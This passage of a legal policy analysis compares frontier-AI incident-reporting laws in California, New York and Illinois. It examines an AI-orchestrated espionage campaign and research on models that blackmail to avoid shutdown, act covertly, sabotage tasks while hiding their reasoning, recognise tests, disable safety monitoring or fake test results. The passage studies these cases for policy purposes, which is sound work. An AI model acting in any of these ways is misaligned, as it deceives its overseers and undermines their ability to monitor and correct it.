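The New York State Senate's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four categories as SB 53 in almost identical words. It drops the clause on behaviour "other than at the request of a user". A developer would therefore not have to report an agent that opened its own cloud account to finish a task, as in the earlier example, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that met the deception clause.

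New York's legislators had more success with the deadline. Hochul had proposed 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final law keeps the legislature's 72-hour deadline and its standard of reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer with good reason to think its model has injured someone therefore can't wait until it has finished investigating to report it. Developers still don't have to report near misses, because the duty applies only when they believe that an event in one of the four categories has happened.

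Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act repeats the four categories used in California and New York, so it has the same gaps. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill and described the three states' laws as the beginnings of a "de facto national framework".

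| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Sources differ: 2027 or 2028 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
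| Express rulemaking power on incident reporting | Only to designate federal standards | General, including additional reporting requirements | No general power |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) puts the start of incident reporting in Illinois at 1 January 2028, while Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* puts the Act's entry into force a year earlier. The statute better supports the earlier date, because it expressly delays safety frameworks and independent audits until 2028 but sets no separate start date for incident reports.

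New York and Illinois also allow developers to follow a federal standard, on stricter terms than California's. In New York, a developer that follows one must send the state copies of its federal incident reports. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

### Who can change the definition

New York's rulemaking power could eventually matter more than its shorter deadline. The new office may consider additional reporting requirements if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency, and the law mentions "post-critical safety incident information". The office could therefore require a full account after the first brief notice, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. It is less certain that the office could also require reports of near misses. The power is broadly worded, but a developer could object that the legislature chose not to make near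 misses reportable.

California has no comparable way to update its list of incidents. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this review does not cover the definition of critical safety incident. The annual reports in New York and Illinois, by contrast, must include any recommended changes to the law as a whole.

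John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument for requiring reports, but also a reason to keep the list of reportable events out of statute, which only legislators can change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also regard SB 53 as a first step in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement it. They think California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

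Limiting the duty to frontier models leaves another gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such models can fall below the 10^26 threshold. California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. A company that has never trained a frontier model has no duty to report in any of the three states.

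## Crime without human involvement: the California clause and the 2025 espionage campaign

SB 53 treats a cyberattack by a frontier model as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same condition applies to a few other crimes. Applying this autonomous-crime clause requires distinguishing a crime committed by a model from a crime committed by a person using one. In September 2025, while the Legislature was passing the bill, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign that fits neither description well. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the hacking, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

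### The wording of the clause

The clause covers a frontier model that does either of two things without meaningful human involvement:

- carries out a "cyberattack";
- engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretence, "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

Meeting the clause is not enough to make an event reportable, because the definition of catastrophic risk also has casualty and damage thresholds. The same definition also determines what large developers must cover in their published safety frameworks and in their summaries of risk from internal use. A developer can therefore leave human-directed hacking out of both unless another part of the definition covers it.

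The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) justifies the clause on the ground that frontier models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting", so they could commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies could not. The statute sets a stricter test than that explanation suggests, because an agent given minimal prompting can still be closely supervised, as when a person prompts it once and then watches everything it does.

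SB 53 does not define "cyberattack". In ordinary use the word covers almost any hostile intrusion, but American military doctrine distinguishes attacks, which disrupt or destroy systems, from exploitation, which collects intelligence. Under the narrow meaning, an agent that quietly copied a billion dollars' worth of trade secrets would not have carried out a cyberattack, although it might have committed theft. The broad meaning fits the Act better, because the Act counts the loss of intangible property as damage. Even under the broad meaning, it is unclear when an attack begins, since an agent may spend hours mapping a company's network and never get in.

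The comparison with a human applies only to the four named crimes, so a cyberattack counts even if it is not a crime. Taken literally, the clause would cover a security test that the system's owner had agreed to, though a court would probably read in an exception. The California Legislature expressly excluded lawful activity of the federal government, but not of foreign governments.

SB 53's condition about human involvement is narrower than that of either earlier bill. The model must act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of the three takes the event outside the clause. SB 53 combines the stricter adjective "meaningful" from New York's first RAISE bill with SB 1047's longer list of forms of human involvement.

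The Act also does not specify whose involvement counts. It uses the word "human", which on its face includes the developer's staff, a paying customer and a criminal.

### An imaginary human defendant

California cannot prosecute a model. The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" lets the law apply the elements of familiar crimes to a model's conduct without declaring that the model is a criminal or deserves punishment. Federal law similarly defines juvenile delinquency as a violation that would have been a crime if an adult had committed it. However, every crime on California's list requires a state of mind. A court in a delinquency case can look for the child's actual state of mind, but people disagree about whether a model has one.

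| Crime | Mental element for a human, in outline | Difficulty with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Malice, which can be an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life | Without malice, an unlawful killing is manslaughter, which is not on the list |
| Assault | A deliberate act, knowing the facts that make physical force likely | An agent controlling a machine may have no record of who is standing near it |
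| Extortion | An intent to obtain something through force or fear | An agent may write a threat without any sign that it expects to gain from it |
| Theft | Usually an intent to deprive the owner permanently | An agent may move money by mistake |
| Theft by false pretence | Knowledge that a statement is false, and an intent to defraud | Models often make false statements by mistake |

One draft of SB 1047 dealt with this by specifying a human "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no such phrase, so its readers have to decide what mental state to attribute to the hypothetical human.

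They could treat goal-directed behaviour as intent. An agent that looks for an account with money in it, tries several ways to get in and moves the money where the owner cannot reach it has behaved as a thief would, whatever is going on inside it. Juries usually infer a human defendant's intent from behaviour too. But this approach gives an odd result when someone has lied to the model. The attackers in the 2025 campaign told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. A human employee who honestly believed that would probably not be guilty of theft, because he would think the owner had agreed. The law would blame the person who deceived him. If the same reasoning applies to a model, a criminal can keep a theft off California's list by giving the model an innocent explanation.

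A regulator could more simply look only at the outward act and assume that the imaginary human had the usual guilty mind. It could then work from bank records and logs without debating whether the AI had intent. This reading strains the wording, because taking someone's property does not "constitute the crime" of theft without intent. It would also count a payment sent to the wrong account as theft. The damage threshold keeps that second problem small, because a government would want to hear about an agent's mistake that cost somebody more than $1 billion, whether or not it resembled theft.

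Another possibility is to use the state of mind of the developer or user, but this conflicts with the rest of the clause. If a user means to steal and directs the agent throughout, that supervision takes the theft outside the clause. If nobody meant the agent to steal, there is no criminal intent to attribute to it. The approach works mainly when a person sets an agent to steal and then leaves it unsupervised. It also fits the text badly, because the words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" refer to a hypothetical human, not the actual developer or user.

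The outward act is the most workable test for a reporting duty. Criminal law requires a guilty mind mainly out of fairness to the accused, and an incident report does not convict anyone. However, a developer facing a fine for not reporting an accident could still argue, with support from the clause's text, that no crime would have occurred.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the fullest account of the 2025 campaign, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China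 does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. Anthropic's shorter web summary put the human part at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. Besides choosing the targets, the operators decided:

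- whether to move from reconnaissance to an active attack;
- whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network;
- which data to take and keep.

The full report gives two examples of how long this took. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator therefore worked at most about a sixth as long as Claude, and possibly closer to a hundredth.

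It is less clear what the 80 to 90 per cent measures, because the full report gives it as a share of "tactical operations" and the web summary as a share of the whole campaign. The difference matters because choosing a target might be only one task among hundreds, but the campaign could not go ahead without it. Anthropic also inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, not from a direct record of what the operators did. The day after publishing the web summary, the company corrected its claim about speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request, but it does not show how often a person was checking the results.

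Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card calls the announcement a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help others recognise an attack. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports the same complaint from a consultant. It also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Other researchers argued from experience that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and automated attacks little better than decades-old tools.

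That last argument holds up less well as a general claim now, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a year later. Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, had already warned that it would be foolish to assume AI-enabled hacking would stay weak. Accusations about Anthropic's motives do not show that its figures are wrong. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because nobody outside the company could check from what it had published whether Claude did 85 per cent of the work or 50.

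Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave a more qualified account under oath in December 2025. According to the hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he repeated the 80 to 90 per cent figure but told members that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. He added that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques and that Anthropic had taken steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. Sharing these indicators may have helped the partners defend themselves, but it does not let independent researchers test the claim of autonomy.

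### Whether brief approvals are meaningful

Anthropic's descriptions could support either side of a legal argument. The full report refers to "minimal human oversight" but also has a section headed "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". The web summary describes an attack without "substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the label "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

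A developer that wanted to avoid reporting such an attack would point out that the operators chose every target and that the framework waited for their permission before the most serious steps. A refusal at any of these points would have prevented much of the harm. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, and most people would say that a manager supervises a team even if she reads only its summaries. The operators also had reason to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that did not work.

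On the other hand, someone who approves hours of work in two minutes may be doing little more than clicking a button. The operators relied largely on Claude's account of what it had found, which was sometimes false. Between approvals, the model decided on its own how to proceed. If every approval counted as "meaningful", however hurried or uninformed, the word would have no effect in the clause.

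One could object that the operators' involvement should not count as oversight at all. In AI policy, human oversight usually means a person placed to catch a system's errors and stop it doing harm, whereas the GTG-1002 operators were there to cause harm. On this view, only supervision aimed at preventing crime is "meaningful", and the campaign had none until Anthropic noticed it. This reading fits the clause's purpose, but the wording gives it little support. SB 53 refers to "human" oversight without any condition about motive, and its drafters seem to have wanted to separate crimes by machines from crimes by people who use them.

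A more promising argument is that only part of the attack has to be unsupervised. The Act refers to a single incident "involving" a model that engages in unsupervised conduct, and does not require that people be absent from the whole incident. If Claude broke into a system on its own after receiving permission to attack, a lawyer could treat what it did in the hours between approvals as the relevant conduct. The developer would answer that permitting an attack counts as supervising it. Whether that answer succeeds should depend on how much the operator knew about what would follow. An operator who approves a specific method against a specific system has supervised its use, but one who approves "exploitation" in general has left most of the decisions to the model.

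On the facts Anthropic gave, the campaign as a whole probably falls outside the clause, because the operators picked the targets and controlled each major escalation. The case is close, and another company could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from the same logs. Anthropic notified the authorities, but it would have had no duty to report the campaign to Cal OES even if the clause applied, because SB 53 was not yet in force and Anthropic described no casualties or financial loss near the Act's thresholds.

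### The criminal whose supervision cancels the report

Suppose an agent disables the computers that control a regional power grid and 60 people die. The gang behind the attack might give the agent its goal and leave it to run unsupervised, or a gang member might stay at the screen and make an informed decision at each stage. The clause covers only the unsupervised attack. Yet the deaths are the same in both cases, the developer's records would be equally useful to the authorities, and the supervised attack is, if anything, more blameworthy.

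Another part of the definition covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but it probably does not apply here because the supervised agent obeys its user completely. A lawyer might argue that the agent has escaped its *developer's* control because the gang got past the safeguards, but then the gang, not the model, evaded that control.

SB 53 imposes no such condition on weapons. Expert-level help with making a biological weapon counts as a route to catastrophic risk even if a person directs every step. The Legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that justified the Act, and they mention malicious use as well as malfunctions. Yet legislators dropped the July text's coverage of cyberattacks that a model only assisted, so the clause excludes most misuse.

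One reason to limit the clause is that police already investigate crimes by people. Another is that criminals use AI for hacking often enough that reporting every case could overwhelm Cal OES. One Anthropic study drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. However, the casualty and damage thresholds would already exclude nearly all such cases. The autonomy condition removes the rare disasters large enough to pass those thresholds, and a government has little reason to want fewer reports of those.

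Two thefts from 2026 show that autonomy is a poor guide to the scale of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links both to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. In the first, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing the data of about 200 customers of a software company. In the second, which affected thousands of customer organisations, a person used Claude mainly as an aid, to understand the victim's systems and build tools for extracting data. If both had caused a billion dollars of damage, only the first would have had much chance of falling within the clause.

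It is uncertain whether even the more automated theft happened without human involvement. Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed what to take. The same report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. In the group's phishing operations, the human mainly adjusted automated workflows when they needed refining. That is less involvement than approving each stage, but designing and repairing the system that commits a crime might still count as supervision.

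The cases can be arranged by how much a person did. The last column assumes that an event meets the Act's other conditions.

| What the model does | What the person does | Example | Within the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains systems and builds tools | Directs the theft | ShinyHunters affiliate, theft affecting thousands of organisations | No |
| Carries out whole stages, then waits | Chooses targets and approves escalation | GTG-1002 | Probably not, but arguable |
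| Runs a repeated process | Designs the process and adjusts it | Russian group's phishing | Arguable |
| Pursues a criminal goal to the end | Sets the goal and leaves | The gang that went home | Probably |
| Commits a crime that nobody asked for | Nothing | An agent told to raise money steals it | Yes |

The clause might not cover a crime in which a gang gives an AI agent a goal and then leaves it to act alone, because the gang's instructions might count as "intervention". The better reading is that they do not. Almost every agent starts with an instruction from someone, so the clause would apply to almost nothing if an initial instruction counted as intervention.

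### Evidence of autonomy, and who holds it

To decide whether supervision was meaningful, an investigator would want the original instructions, a timed log of the agent's actions and a record of each approval. Knowing what the person saw before approving, and whether they ever refused, would also help. A refusal or a changed plan is good evidence that the person was exercising judgment, while a long series of approvals given within seconds of receiving lengthy reports suggests that they were not.

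If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer holds much of this information, including the prompts, the outputs and the time between them. For the study of banned accounts, Anthropic summarized the activity it had observed on each one. But a prompt sent by a program may look the same as one sent by a person. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers' own software tracked progress and moved the operation from one stage to the next. The attackers may have given some approvals in the conversation with Claude and others inside software that Anthropic could not inspect.

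Attackers can scatter the evidence further. GTG-1002 spread its work across many accounts, so no single account showed the whole campaign. For about three weeks, a ShinyHunters affiliate used an AI access key stolen from a victim, and the account details would have pointed to the wrong organisation. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. If an attacker combines models from several companies, each developer has only part of the record. If the model runs on the attacker's own computers, there may be no record with any developer.

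Victims can supply network logs, which show when an intruder acted and how quickly. The speed can help distinguish a machine's actions from a person's, but it cannot show whether a person was approving the next step. The hours of activity can reveal more about human involvement. Graham told Congress that the GTG-1002 operators kept Chinese working hours, stopping for lunch and national holidays. He offered this as evidence of who they were. It also suggests that the campaign depended on people being at work, though it might show only when they started new tasks.

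Governments have had little evidence of their own against which to check a developer's account. In its letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on the company's "analysis and telemetry" to describe how much of the work Claude did. Bengio and colleagues also cite security analyses by AI companies as evidence that attackers are using AI in real operations. A company may have reason to stress its model's independence when it publicises a threat, as Card suspected, and to stress human supervision when autonomy would trigger a legal duty. SB 53 offers some protection by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Two quite different accounts could both qualify as reasonable because the word "meaningful" is so open to interpretation.

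Uncertainty about human supervision also affects the reporting deadline. After detecting the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its full extent. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident. A developer that knows its model has caused a disaster, but cannot yet tell whether a person was supervising, could argue that it has not yet discovered such an incident. That argument is weaker under New York's standard of reasonable belief.

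## Deceiving the developer: the California clause and the evidence from models

The deception clause is the only part of California's definition of a critical safety incident that can apply before anyone is harmed. It can apply whether or not a human is supervising the model. However, all five of its conditions must hold, and most published evidence of deception by models fails at least one, usually because researchers obtained it in tests designed to provoke deception.

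### Five conditions

To trigger the clause, a frontier model must:

- use "deceptive techniques";
- use them against its frontier developer;
- use them to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior";
- do so in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 defines only one of the contentious terms, catastrophic risk. The word "techniques" suggests a method more than a slip, but California law ordinarily reads a plural as including the singular, so one forged record could be enough. The deception does not have to succeed. A model that forges a log has used a deceptive technique even if the developer catches it within seconds.

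Lying to customers or the public falls outside the clause, because the model must deceive its developer. A developer is usually a company that acts through its staff, so an OpenAI engineer who uses an OpenAI model is both a user and part of the developer. Lying to that engineer could therefore count, but telling the same lie to an engineer at a bank would not. The controls must also be the developer's, which excludes any monitoring the bank built for itself.

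"Controls" could mean only the barriers that limit a model's actions, such as a sandbox or a list of permissions. It could also include the tests a developer uses to decide how many safeguards a model needs. On that broader reading, a model that falsifies a test result may be subverting a control even if it switches nothing off.

Elsewhere, SB 53 addresses the same danger without mentioning deception. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This phrase is broader, because an agent that turned off a monitor and reported this openly would have circumvented oversight without deceiving anyone. The Legislature used it in setting out what companies must plan for, but not what they must report.

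Arnold and Llerena consider the condition on catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. A model that undermines monitoring has moved closer to evading its developer's control, which SB 53 lists as one way a catastrophe could occur, but most such behaviour would not lead to anything close to 50 deaths. The word "demonstrates" helps a little because, like the wording of New York's first RAISE bill, it seems to cover an event that reveals an existing danger without adding to it. However, SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. Arnold and Llerena also object that a basic reporting duty should not depend on several contested conditions all being met at once.

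### What counts as deceptive

A law could define deception by its outward pattern, and call a model deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others that serve its goal. An investigator could compare what an agent did with what it reported over many runs, and see whether the errors favour the agent. A model that often reports failed tests as passed, and almost never the reverse, would meet this definition, but a model that made both mistakes equally often would not.

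A reporting duty concerns a particular incident, but one false statement cannot establish a pattern, so the developer would have to search old logs or run the agent again to look for one. A definition based on outward behaviour would also cover a model that learned to sound too certain because the people rating its answers preferred confidence, though many people would hesitate to call that deception.

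The alternative is to require intention, which means explaining how a model can intend anything. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2023 paper *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not itself hold. Call the deceiver S, the target T and the proposition φ. In simplified form, S deceives T about φ if:

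- S intentionally causes T's decision, d;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour, which avoids the question of whether a machine has an inner life. Under their definition, a system believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

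Intention depends on what S would have done if the outcome had been certain anyway. Let π be what S actually did, π′ an honest alternative, U the payoff to S and E the expected value. S chose π in order to bring about d if π′ would have been at least as good for S once d was guaranteed:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, d guaranteed]

Suppose a coding agent tells an engineer that all its tests pass, and the engineer approves the code. Two tests had actually failed, and the agent had seen the failures and kept trying to fix them, so it was not acting as though all the tests passed. The agent earns 1 point if the engineer approves the code and loses 0.1 for the work of writing a false report. Lying therefore earns 0.9, while honesty earns 0 because the engineer would have rejected the code. If approval had been guaranteed, honesty would have earned 1, more than lying. The false report counts as deception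 because the agent lied to get the approval.

In a variant of this case, the agent earns 1 point for filing a report in a standard template that happens to include the line "all tests pass", and nothing for approval. If it leaves the line out, it earns 0 even if approval is guaranteed. The engineer is misled exactly as before, and the logs could be identical to those from the first case, but the definition is not met because the agent did not write the line to win approval.

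The definition does suggest an experiment in which a developer runs the agent again with one condition changed and checks whether the false statement disappears. For example, the developer could tell the agent that the engineer has already approved the code. OpenAI plans broadly similar work on its agents that interfered with monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company will build paired evaluations, repeatedly sample how the agents continue from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. That research could easily take longer than the 15 days California allows for a report.

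Defining belief by behaviour also helps a regulator when the target of deception is software. Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, and a lawyer could argue that software cannot be deceived. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a monitoring program that passes a dangerous run as safe has a false belief, because it acts as it would if the run were safe. The definition requires the target to be fooled, so a legislature that borrowed it would need to add failed attempts, which a reporting law should also cover.

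The outward test suits a reporting duty better, since a report is supposed to start the inquiry into why a model acted as it did. But California's text gives some support to a developer who argues that intention is required. The clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which most naturally means that subversion was the purpose.

### What experiments have found

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, which tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model with control of a company's email account learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers deliberately left it few ways to prevent the shutdown other than blackmail. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash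 each attempted blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent.

These percentages come from tests that left the models few alternatives, so they are weak evidence of how often models would do the same in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Even if the deception clause covered tests, it would fit this behaviour poorly, because a blackmailer's threat can be truthful and the executive worked for the fictional company using the model, not for its developer.

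OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments that are closer to what the clause covers. The researchers counted "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found problematic behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a rule against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results.

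*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarises a study of sabotage and its concealment in newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed models partway through an act of sabotage and observed whether they continued. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, and its Opus 4.7 Preview never did. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning looked innocent and did not match its actions. The figure for the older Opus 4.6 was 5 per cent.

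OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, OpenAI's published account of the model and its testing, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A LessWrong commentary titled *GPT-6 Astra* calls this the dangerous combination, a model that misbehaves less often but is better at hiding it when it does. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from behaviour that the monitor missed.

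Nearly all this evidence comes from tests that researchers designed to reveal deception, sabotage or similar behaviour. The simulation of Codex tasks is a partial exception, since its material came from real work. There is less evidence from ordinary use, but the amount is growing. In *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, AINews describes a system that has reviewed tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents. A reader commenting on OpenAI's account of that monitoring quotes the company as having seen no evidence of "motivations beyond the original task", such as self-preservation. The reader found this hard to reconcile with other evidence in the same account, and asked whether a model that had begun to scheme would report on a copy of itself.

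### Why the clause leaves out tests for deception

A developer that tests thoroughly for deception will find more of it than one that tests little. If developers had to report every positive result to the state, the careful company would have the worse record, and its lawyers might advise it to test less. The exclusion removes that incentive to test less. It also prevents an excessive number of reports. At o3's original rate of 13 per cent, 10,000 test runs would produce about 1,300 covert actions, most of them variations on a few invented situations.

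These are good reasons not to treat each result as an emergency, but they do not justify leaving the government uninformed about the overall findings. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because internal tests had found more deception than in its predecessors. If those tests were designed to elicit deception, the clause did not require OpenAI to report the results, however alarming. Yet a government would presumably want to know about results that lead a company to withhold its next flagship product.

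SB 53's other provisions only partly fill this gap. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, which may never happen with a cancelled model. The developer's periodic summaries to Cal OES could cover the model if staff use it internally and the company has assessed the resulting catastrophic risk.

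The exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. If a model lies to its developer during an ordinary test of programming ability, the developer cannot rely on the exclusion. A test plan written beforehand would be the best evidence of what the developer meant to elicit. Without one, a company could claim after a surprising result that it had been testing for deception.

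### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Anthropic ran a variation of the blackmail experiment in which Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The difference is large enough to cast doubt on low rates of misbehaviour in tests that a model can recognise. It does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because some other feature of a run could have influenced both.

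The UK AI Security Institute found signs that newer models also recognised they were being tested. When asked afterwards, every model classified all the sabotage transcripts as evaluations, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, though the question itself may have suggested the answer, which weakens this evidence. Opus 4.7 Preview mentioned being tested in 21.7 per cent of runs without being asked, the highest rate the institute had recorded. Another problem was that researchers had written the opening of the sabotage themselves, and a model that recognised the words as not its own had little reason to continue.

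OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it is being graded, rewarded or monitored. In its change log for the Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is meant to show. OpenAI measures metagaming only where the model puts it into words, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning may appear to metagame less. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed in 97.6 per cent of runs on one evaluation. It also criticises OpenAI for comparing Sol's and Astra's rates on only three evaluations.

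SB 53's exclusion depends on whether the developer designed an evaluation to elicit the deceptive behaviour, while the model's behaviour may depend on whether it classifies the situation as an evaluation. A model can mistake an evaluation for real use, or real use for an evaluation.

An agent doing real work may wrongly conclude that it is being tested and disable a safeguard because it expects no real consequences. The exclusion for evaluations does not apply, because nobody was running one. The developer might call this a misunderstanding, but the safeguard is still disabled.

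The opposite case, in which a model recognises a test built to elicit sabotage and behaves perfectly in order to pass, is harder. If the developer concludes that the model is safe and gives it more freedom, the model has misled its developer about what it would do elsewhere and has defeated the control that was supposed to catch it. The developer could argue that the exclusion applies because this happened in the context of an evaluation. A regulator could answer that the test was designed to elicit sabotage, not a pretence of good behaviour, so the developer was never testing for "this behavior". The regulator has the better reading if the test was only for sabotage, but the exclusion probably applies if the developer was also looking for models that fake obedience.

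Making tests more realistic makes them even harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI built its simulation for Astra from real internal tasks, and a developer could go further by mixing hidden tests into its employees' daily work. If an agent then deceived an engineer on a genuine task, the company might claim that its whole internal deployment was a continuing evaluation. A regulator should resist that claim, because otherwise a company could exempt all its internal use from the clause by calling it a test.

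### Four events under the clause

The table applies the conditions to three kinds of deception and to OpenAI's disclosure of October 2026.

| Event | Deceptive? | Against the developer? | Subverts its controls or monitoring? | Outside an excluded evaluation? | Materially increased catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model fakes the result of a programming test | Probably | Depends who runs the test | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
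| A model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tests count as controls | Yes, unless the test looks for underperformance | Possibly |
| A model falsely tells a customer that it has finished a task | Probably | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| OpenAI's agents interfere with monitoring | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena describe a faked result found by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. METR is not the model's developer, though it might be testing on a developer's behalf. More importantly, a model that fakes success looks more capable than it is, which should make its developer more cautious. The case would be different if the faked result concerned safety, for example if an agent had to check that a monitoring tool worked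 and invented a passing score.

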